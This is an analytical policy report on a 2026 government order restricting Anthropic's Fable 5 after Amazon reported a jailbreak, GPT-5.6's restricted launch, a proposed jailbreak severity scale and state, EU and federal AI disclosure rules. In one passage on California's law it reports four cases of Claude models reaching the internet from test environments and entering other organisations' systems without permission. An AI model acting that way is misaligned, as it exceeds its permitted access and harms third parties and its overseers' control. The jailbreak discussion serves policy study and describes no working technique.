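Anthropic based its defence on finding that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration, and the eight it named included Haiku 4.5, a much smaller Claude model. If an attacker can get the same help from a model that anyone can download, blocking that help in Fable 5 adds little protection.

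This is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration did little harm. It is weaker evidence about the bypass, because a technique that works on simple flaws might also work on difficult ones. To find out, testers would need tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. They could then measure how much of Mythos 5's advantage the bypass unlocks:

share unlocked = (*F* − *W*) / (*M* − *W*)

Here *F* is the score of Fable 5 with the bypass, *W* is the score of the best widely available model, and *M* is the score of Mythos 5. The table gives three hypothetical results.

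| Test | *W* | *F* | *M* | Share unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple flaws | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 / 0, so unknown |
| Difficult flaws, bypass fails | 10% | 10% | 60% | 0% |
| Difficult flaws, bypass works | 10% | 55% | 60% | 90% |

Amazon's test seems to have been close to the first row. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement describes no test on harder targets and gives no success rates. A model that finds a flaw once in 20 attempts "could identify" it, but would be much less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time.

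After Fable 5's return, Anthropic said that it aims to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and that it blocks some easier searches only as a safety margin. So whether Amazon had found a dangerous failure or only a gap in that margin depended on what rival models could do, which nobody could have determined from Anthropic's documents alone.

### Who checked Anthropic's claim

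Anthropic was losing customers because of the order when it ran these tests, so outside evidence matters. The most detailed came from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who appears to have been the only outside expert to read Amazon's report at the time. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They then needed several manual steps to turn the model's answers into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considered this normal defensive work and thought any attempt to block it would make the model worse at defence.

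The planted flaws matter because a model can't recall them from its training data. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" in the demonstration it had reviewed. Its later comparison is more convincing because it covered the flaws in the report more generally.

Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, which is a reason for some caution. But Moussouris also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. The blog post gives an interpretation of the report and doesn't describe new tests of the models.

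*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that GPT-5.5, Kimi and other Claude models could do similar code reviews. The signatories knew these tools from their own work, but Moussouris notes that colleagues who signed had not yet read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence about AI models in general than about the bypass.

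UK AISI had also published results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* gives pass rates on expert tasks of 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. In a simulated attack on a company network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3. These results support the letter's argument, but Mythos 5 may have been considerably better than Mythos Preview, its predecessor.

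CAISI's assessment should carry the most weight, because CAISI is the Commerce Department's testing body and had no obvious reason to favour Anthropic over its own department. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers thought highly even of the safeguards in place when the department issued the order. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it concerns the safeguards rather than how Fable 5 compares with weaker models.

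On this evidence, Amazon had probably obtained nothing that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. The technique might still have worked on harder tasks, but the manual work it needed makes it an unlikely way to get Mythos 5's full abilities.

### GPT-5.6 gets a different procedure

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied and began a limited preview on 26 June. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* says about 20 organisations were approved.

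CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had cleared a wide release. OpenAI released the model to the public two days later, with the system card that disclosed UK AISI's universal jailbreaks. In a Fortune news report, Forlini and Kahn judged these jailbreaks at least as severe as the one that had led to the controls on Fable 5.

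| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the jailbreak | Amazon, after launch | UK AISI, before launch |
| What it unblocked | Finding flaws in supplied code; one exploit demonstration | Long tasks in finding flaws and developing exploits |
| Fixes | None at the time of the order | Fixes for the reported jailbreaks by launch, with similar ones expected |
| Government action | Binding order three days after launch | Request to limit the launch |
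| Restricted period | 12 June to 1 July | 26 June to 9 July |

Forlini and Kahn's judgment looks right based on the published descriptions, and may even be too mild. Amazon got help with one kind of task, while UK AISI's jailbreaks worked across many kinds. However, the institute's privileged access made its jailbreaks easier to find.

The government also intervened in the release of GPT-5.6, so the two cases differ less than a comparison of events after each launch suggests. OpenAI's model spent 13 days in a restricted preview, and Anthropic's spent about 19 days offline. But OpenAI could serve some customers throughout and plan its launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using.

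### Did the government have a consistent reason?

In June, an administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. That could explain why officials took no similar action against GPT-5.5, even though UK AISI had jailbroken it too.

This reasoning is harder to apply to GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. UK AISI's results also suggest comparable capability. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the simulated network attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 18 per cent of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that GPT-5.6 was better. Kahn reports that Mythos was the first model to complete both of UK AISI's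 simulated networks, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol completed only one of the two described in its card. Mythos 5 may therefore still have been ahead.

The companies' conduct before launch is a better explanation. OpenAI began showing officials its model before the Fable 5 order, accepted a limited release and worked on fixing the jailbreaks it knew about. Anthropic had also given notice of its launch and worked with government testers, but the administration believed the company had refused to act on a warning. If this explanation is right, officials were responding to how well each company cooperated at least as much as to how severe the jailbreaks were.

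The White House gave a different account in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). An official denied that OpenAI had needed clearance and said decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited an executive order of 2 June that rules out mandatory licensing of AI models. Export controls are legally separate from permission to release a model, but the practical effect on Anthropic on 12 June would have been nearly the same.

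None of these statements compares the two sets of jailbreaks. The Center for AI Safety cites a Financial Times report that the White House was speeding up work on a more systematic approach, with CAISI and the NSA helping to set and monitor standards. That approach would address the lack of a common procedure but wouldn't explain the earlier decisions.

### What officials could have looked up in June

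UK AISI's spring results and Anthropic's long system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were public and could have helped officials judge whether Fable 5's capabilities were new. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that the card gave more information on model comparisons than the OpenAI and Google cards its reviewers had examined. It also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results.

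Scores from the same independent tester can also be hard to compare across reports. In the spring, UK AISI scored GPT-5.5 at 71.4 per cent on its expert tasks. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports UK AISI scores on expert-level tasks of 85.0 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 95.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 26 points above Mythos Preview's 68.6, but much of that lead could come from changes in the tasks or test conditions, or from chance, because GPT-5.5's own score is almost 14 points higher in the later report.

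Nobody had published a test of how other models responded to Amazon's requests, but officials could have commissioned one. CAISI could have given several models the same code and both versions of the request, repeated each attempt, and added some harder flaws that only Mythos 5 was known to find. A first round on code that Amazon had already prepared might have taken hours rather than weeks.

According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers gave their requests to Opus and Mythos as well as Fable 5. If the report showed that Opus could find the same flaws, officials had evidence for Anthropic's main argument before they issued the order.

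### Reasons outside the documents

Better comparisons would have mattered less if the jailbreak wasn't the only reason for the order. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, and the Washington Examiner reports suspicions that a group linked to China had used Mythos 5. Such a group would not need to jailbreak Fable 5, so comparing Fable 5 with weaker models would not help assess that danger.

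The form of the order fits this concern quite well. A ban based on nationality is an odd response to a jailbreak, which works for American criminals too, but it makes more sense as a response to foreign access. The government also restored access to Mythos 5 for selected US organisations first. However, Sacks said publicly that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. The two concerns may have reinforced each other.

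Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had put Anthropic on a supply-chain blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models without restrictions. Anthropic was suing over that decision, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). According to Steptoe, Dean Ball, a policy expert who had worked in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

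Hostility alone doesn't explain why the government soon restricted OpenAI too, or why it let Fable 5 return within three weeks. But without the order's text or the evidence behind it, outsiders can't tell whether the reason was classified or political, and a system card wouldn't include either kind of reason.

### The cost of being open

If a company that reports its weaknesses is more likely to face restrictions, it has a reason to report fewer of them. Suppose openness is worth $10 million to a developer in trust and useful advice, while a forced withdrawal would cost it $400 million. The developer loses by being open if this raises the chance of a withdrawal by more than

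10 / 400 = 2.5 percentage points

Even a small difference in how officials treat open and secretive companies could therefore change what developers publish.

The Fable 5 case only partly fits this pattern, because Amazon's report to officials, not a disclosure in Anthropic's card, led to the order. OpenAI published worse findings about GPT-5.6 and kept it on the market, an outcome that would encourage other companies to be candid. If officials had withdrawn GPT-5.6 because of UK AISI's results, developers would have had a strong reason to give the institute less access or leave its findings out of their cards.

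The incentive problem is clearer for outside review. Kahn reports an unnamed source's claim that Anthropic had inflamed tensions with the White House by consulting Moussouris, whom officials there regarded as politically hostile. If that contributed to the order, getting a second opinion hurt Anthropic. Another company in the same position might keep the report to itself, leaving officials with only the accuser's and the developer's accounts.

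Rivals also have an incentive to use jailbreak reports against each other. Every frontier model probably has some jailbreak, so a competitor that searches long enough will find one and can report it to the government. There is no evidence that Amazon acted for this reason, and as a major investor in Anthropic, it stood to lose from the company's troubles. But if officials act on a single report without running the same tests on other models, they may restrict the company whose rivals searched hardest rather than the one with the weakest safeguards.

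Officials could reduce these incentives by judging every jailbreak on what it adds to existing tools and whether the developer has fixed it, regardless of who reported it. They could also give a developer that reports a flaw promptly a fixed period to repair it, with an immediate suspension only if tests show that the flaw gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. Complete immunity for disclosed flaws would go too far, since a company could then admit to a dangerous weakness and release the model anyway.

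## Rating how severe a jailbreak is

Officials and developers can judge a jailbreak by what it adds to existing tools only if both measure that the same way. Anthropic proposed a method when Fable 5 returned after the export controls. It announced four criteria on 30 June 2026 and soon published a draft rating scale, which Mitchell (2026) described on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

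Officials need a severity rating because no developer can block every jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a proof in June that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. If someone can always find a jailbreak, officials learn little about how worried they should be from hearing that someone has found one.

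### Four scores and a total

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (no severity), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A rater determines the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What the rater judges | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
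| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have | No gain | Output at the level of a security expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack | The user needs great skill with AI models | The model does most of the work |
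| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain is about the hacking skill a jailbreak provides, and ease of weaponization is about the prompting skill needed to get it. If a model writes an expert-level exploit, but only after a specialist has spent a week prompting it, the jailbreak scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

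Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 100 possible flaws in a program and only 5 are real. The attacker then needs an expert to pick out the 5, which is the kind of help the model was supposed to replace.

The rater scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the rater adds the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level.

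Raters may raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, a weakness the developer can't fix soon, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed ones.

The floor prevents a developer from calculating a high level and then explaining it away. To get a lower level, the developer has to argue for lower scores on the axes, where others can see what it is disputing. The drawback is that if the scores are correct but the calculation exaggerates the danger, the developer still can't lower the level.

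### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool that a huge number of Java programs used. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers and became public in December 2021.

Suppose someone had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell, when no other tool or model could. The capability gain would have been well above zero, so the rater would have scored the other axes too. The rater might also have raised the final level, since Anthropic's example of an output that is dangerous enough by itself is a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

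If someone uses the same jailbreak today and the model finds the same flaw, the jailbreak gets CJS-0. The baseline has changed because every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero.

A CJS level therefore needs a date, because two companies could report the same jailbreak six months apart, give it different levels, and both be right.

### The Frontier Model Forum takes it up

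In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, proposed its own scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 10 November 2026) reported that the scale rates capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond to three of Anthropic's axes.

The Frontier Model Forum is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026 and will then revise the text. It also plans to update the scale as new jailbreaks appear and existing techniques change. Anyone comparing two ratings will therefore have to check that both raters used the same version.

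The move to the Frontier Model Forum brings in more of the industry. Anthropic had named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners in its draft, and news items on the Forum's *Publications* page also link OpenAI and Meta to the organisation. But membership doesn't commit a company to rating its own jailbreaks this way, and the scale is of little use for comparing companies until they publish ratings.

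Anthropic's draft covers only cybersecurity, and the Forum describes its own scale as part of its work on AI and cyber risks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) welcomed Anthropic's draft but called for similar work in other areas where misuse could be catastrophic.

Biology would probably need different scoring rules. Anthropic gives its top score for capability gain only to jailbreaks that provide help useful to experts, but the main concern at the lower biology thresholds is that a model could help people with little training. A jailbreak that taught a novice to make a known pathogen could get a middling score for capability gain, even though those thresholds are meant to catch exactly that kind of help.

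### What happened to the scale for software flaws

Anthropic modelled its draft on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS gives software makers, their customers and regulators a common language, and Anthropic wants the same for jailbreaks.

Log4Shell still has the maximum CVSS score of 10 that it had in December 2021, because the base score describes the flaw itself. A CJS level instead describes what a jailbreak adds to the tools available on the day of the rating, so it is more useful for deciding what to fix now but harder to compare over time.

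CVSS has not worked well as a guide to what to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that organisations relying on CVSS severity alone do no better than if they picked flaws at random. The basic score leaves out whether attackers are using a flaw and whether they can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced its CVSS-based repair rules with a decision procedure that takes such facts into account.

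Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that use it can reduce their risk as much as those that use CVSS, with an eighth of the repair work. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would need data on real misuse, most of which is in the developers' own logs.

The CJS scale avoids one weakness of CVSS, because a rater has to consider what attackers can already do and how easily they can get the technique. But it doesn't account for where the model is running. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot could get the same level as a jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers, although the second could do far more damage. Resilient Cyber expects that organisations will have to adjust the ratings for this themselves, and doubts that most will, because most didn't adjust their CVSS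 scores.

### When a rival's weak safeguards lower the score

In its criteria of 30 June, Anthropic counted other, weaker AI models among the tools attackers already have. This makes the zero rule awkward, because if one company releases a model that helps anyone write attacks, jailbreaks that get the same help from other companies' models are rated less severe.

A jailbreak's severity rating can depend on whether raters count rivals' jailbroken models as tools available to attackers. Suppose that companies A, B and C have equally good models, that one jailbreak works on all three, and that no other tool gives attackers the same help. If raters count the jailbroken rivals as available, the capability gain is zero for each company, and none has a severe jailbreak to fix, even though attackers would lose something valuable if all three fixed it. If raters count only what the rivals' models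 do without a jailbreak, all three companies have a severe one.

The vendor 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses the opposite rule, treating a jailbreak that works on ten models as far more dangerous than one that works on a single model. Such a jailbreak is presumably more useful to attackers too, since it still works on other models after one company has fixed its own.

The best defence of Anthropic's rule is that it measures what a company can achieve by itself. If A fixes the jailbreak and B and C don't, attackers move to B or C. The subtitle of FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* likewise states that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) takes a similar view of safety frameworks, which it considers most valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative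 to existing tools".

Blocking also hinders defenders. Anthropic argues that if many widely available models can find a certain flaw, it is better to let Fable 5 find it too, so that someone can repair it. This is a good argument for searching code, where a flaw stops being useful to attackers once its owner has repaired it everywhere, but a poor one for ransomware, which Anthropic bans outright because it offers defenders so little. Yet if a jailbreak got Fable 5 to write ransomware no better than what criminals can already get, it would still be rated CJS-0, so that rating doesn't mean the safeguards worked.

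The rule also treats strong and weak models differently. A company whose model is far ahead of all others can get a high level for one narrow failure, while a company with an older model and hardly any safeguards gets zeros. That makes sense if the aim is to find the most urgent danger, but it means the levels don't measure how good a company's safeguards are.

Raters could solve most of this by publishing two scores for capability gain, one measured against everything attackers can use now and one that excludes models with the same jailbreak. A low first score and a high second one would show that the companies share a problem and need to fix it together.

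### Adding up unlike things

A point on any axis adds the same amount to the total.

| Jailbreak | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: an expert-level exploit for one vulnerability, which a trusted tester keeps secret | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Y: slightly better help than existing tools give, on a few tasks, with a technique that is spreading online | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

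The totals are equal, but few security officials would be indifferent between X and Y.

Adding isn't as arbitrary as it looks, though. The harm from a jailbreak depends roughly on how much it helps with each attack, multiplied by how many targets it works on and how many people are able to use it. If each point on any axis multiplies the harm by the same factor *k*, then

*k*^gain × *k*^breadth × *k*^ease × *k*^discoverability = *k*^total

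so equal totals mean equal harm. This also explains why capability gain needs a special rule. A jailbreak that adds nothing does no extra harm, so the product should be zero, but *k*⁰ is 1.

The argument works only if a point is worth about the same on every axis. Suppose a point of capability gain multiplies the harm by 10 and a point on any other axis multiplies it by 3. The harm from X is then 10⁴ × 3 = 30,000 and the harm from Y is 10 × 3⁴ = 810, so X is about 37 times as harmful as Y even though they have the same total. Anthropic calls the levels only "logarithmic in spirit", so we shouldn't expect a point to be worth about the same on every axis.

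Raters can correct some of these errors by raising X above its provisional level, but that brings back the personal judgment that a scoring formula is supposed to limit. Publishing all four scores beside the level would help more, because an official who cares most about expert-level attacks could look at that axis directly.

### Raters who have something to lose

Developers usually rate the jailbreaks of their own models, often by rules that outsiders can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that one developer's most severe finding "might barely raise an eyebrow with another". They also point out that developers have reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstood testing and because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them for negligence.

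Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers. In Gleave's experience, companies listen but dispute the severity and decide for themselves when to fix the problem. Testers also have an interest in the rating, since a severe finding brings them more attention and possibly a larger reward.

A published scale makes such disputes easier to follow but doesn't settle them. The zero rule poses the greatest danger. Suppose that a public, one-line prompt unblocks dozens of hacking tasks. One rater thinks existing tools do all of them equally well, gives a capability gain of 0 and stops at CJS-0. Another sees a small advantage, gives a 1 and adds high scores on the other three axes. This one-point disagreement could move the jailbreak up by several levels.

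Anthropic and the government disagreed on this same point in June. Amazon's jailbreak would have rated CJS-0 on the draft scale if, as Anthropic claimed, other models could find the same flaws. The rule is sensible on its merits, but it deserves scrutiny because it favours Anthropic's side of the dispute, and Anthropic wrote the draft just afterwards.

Anthropic's draft includes worked examples but no test of whether independent raters agree. Franco's results on a similar judgment are discouraging. Given the same answers, the strictest AI judge called more than three times as many harmful as the most lenient did.

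A proper test would be cheap. A developer, a rival, a government institute and an outside expert could each rate the same set of jailbreaks without seeing the others' scores. They should then correct their agreement for chance. For example, suppose two raters each call 80 of 100 jailbreaks minor and 20 serious, and they agree on 80 of the 100. They would agree on 68 by chance alone (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), so the corrected agreement, known as Cohen's kappa, is

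(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. An official who heard only that the raters agreed 80 per cent of the time would trust the ratings too much.

If developers continue to rate jailbreaks of their own models, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include those cases in its published statistics. Resilient Cyber favors giving the scale itself to a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security and is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. Resilient Cyber's author helped found the scoring project, as did people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so the companies would still have a say.

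### What a regulator could compare

The scale is best suited to comparing individual jailbreaks, if the same people rate them on the same date. It would have been useful in the summer of 2026. UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 worked on several kinds of long tasks, so they would probably have scored higher than Amazon's on breadth, and perhaps on capability gain. They might have scored lower on discoverability, because expert testers with privileged access had found them and reported them to OpenAI. Officials could still have disagreed about the total, but they would have known what to test before treating the two companies differently.

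A severity level rates a single jailbreak, so comparing whole models would require more information. Anthropic said in September that it had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1, which could be true whether the model had no high-severity jailbreaks or twenty. The levels also don't reflect how quickly companies fix the jailbreaks they find, except that a rater may raise a level if no remedy is in sight. If two companies each have one CJS-3 jailbreak, and one fixes it in 2 days and the other in 60, attackers have thirty times as long to use the second company's jailbreak.

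Simple counts of confirmed jailbreaks would mislead too, because companies differ in how they receive reports, and a company that ignores them can have a low count. Anthropic lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

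Even the companies with reporting programmes restrict what becomes public. Researchers in Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks need permission to disclose their findings, even after the company has fixed the problem. OpenAI's programme in the same area also requires a confidentiality agreement that covers all findings.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreak reports, rate them by one standard and tell every affected developer. After giving developers time to fix the jailbreaks, it would publish how many each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends CERT/CC reports about AI models.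 A clearinghouse would also see when one jailbreak works on several companies' models, so it could rate the shared weakness once instead of letting each company count the others' failures in its own favour.

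## What disclosure laws and audits require, and whether they make reports comparable

A clearinghouse can compare only the jailbreaks reported to it, and developers would be free not to report theirs. Governments have begun to write rules about what developers must disclose, but most cover risk assessments and incidents rather than jailbreaks. California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws, and the European Union has a code of practice. The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements: an executive order of 2 June 2026 and an accord that six companies signed in September.

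| Regime | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Form | What the form lets readers compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the public and a state office | Basic facts on each model; from large developers, also summaries of risk assessments; incidents | A system card is enough | Basic facts; incidents, but only for officials |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, to the public and a state office | Much the same as in California | Much the same | Much the same |
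| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, to the public and state agencies | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit for large developers from 2028 | A system card is enough | Whether each company kept its own promises |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed, to the EU's AI Office | A model report with the reasons for release and details of each evaluation | Fixed list of contents, free choice of tests | How each company ran its tests, but mostly for officials |
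| US order of 2 June 2026 | Developers that volunteer, to federal agencies | Access to models before release | A classified test of cyber capabilities | Cyber capabilities, but only for officials |
| White House Accord | Six companies, to their own boards | Whether internal controls work | None so far | Nothing so far |

### State laws that accept any system card

California's law came first. It covers every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). With each new model, the developer must publish a transparency report giving its release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. Their transparency reports must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments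 done under that framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

The legislature found that reporting needed to be mandatory, standardised and objective, because the companies' voluntary reports were inconsistent. The act makes reporting mandatory but does little to standardise it. Each developer picks its own tests and thresholds, and can put everything in a system card in whatever order and detail it likes. The act only encourages developers to match the industry's best practices. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch", and much narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

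The act defines a catastrophe more precisely, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Two companies' assessments under the act should therefore concern harm of the same size, though neither company has to state how likely that harm is.

The definition also lets developers disregard the danger from information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. A company therefore can't discount a danger because a rival's model will reveal similar information, though it could under Anthropic's criteria for rating jailbreaks.

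Some reports go only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. The office will publish yearly reports on incidents from January 2027, but these will contain only anonymised and combined information, so only officials will be able to compare companies by name.

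Officials may have few incidents to compare, because the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic probably had no duty under the act to report these cases if nobody was hurt and the models weren't deceiving the company to escape its controls.

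DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three states' laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's audit. The laws differ on deadlines, however. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* gives the same limit for Illinois.

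Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since developers release the same models across the country. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that Illinois lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the US AI market. But the standard only sets which topics developers must cover. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the Illinois act accepts a system card as the report and encourages, but does not require, fuller disclosure.

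The Illinois audit will check whether a large developer complied with the act, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. That includes whether the developer met its own safety commitments, which differ between companies. Suppose company A promises 500 hours of outside red teaming for every model and delivers 450, while company B promises "appropriate testing" and delivers 50 hours. Company A has broken a commitment, but company B may well pass. A reader who saw only the two audit results could wrongly conclude that company B had tested more thoroughly.

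### The EU's model report

The reporting rules in the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) are the most detailed of the six. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's binding AI Act. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on model reports.

Under that chapter, a company sends the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a model report by the time it releases a model in the EU. The company has to justify its view that the remaining risk is acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For each relevant evaluation, it describes the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and any human baseline. It also supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

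These requirements overlap a good deal with the STREAM checklist. The AI Office should now receive the sample questions and descriptions of elicitation that were missing from the three system cards Reed and colleagues examined.

The code still leaves companies free to choose their tests, so the office may receive two well-documented reports that can't be compared. But officials can see why, and the AI Act lets them demand further documents or evaluate a model themselves. Outsiders see much less, because companies publish summaries of their model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can leave out sensitive details.

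### A classified benchmark and a voluntary accord

Only the US executive order provides for a common test. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) requires federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it before release. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* stresses that the arrangement is voluntary.

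If the NSA gives every model the same tasks, tools and time, its results will be far more comparable than anything in the system cards. Hardly anyone will see them, though the order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret benchmark with the EU AI Act's public criteria for classifying models.

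Federal agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme. After a meeting with companies three days later, the White House had no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). In September, a coalition of advocates asked President Trump to release them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A company can't prepare for or challenge a threshold it doesn't know, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it equally to every company.

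President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on 29 September. Each company agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, a team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all reports from the other three. Mascellino notes that the Accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. None of the four layers requires the auditor's findings to be published.

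The companies set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for each to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have held their first board reviews by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

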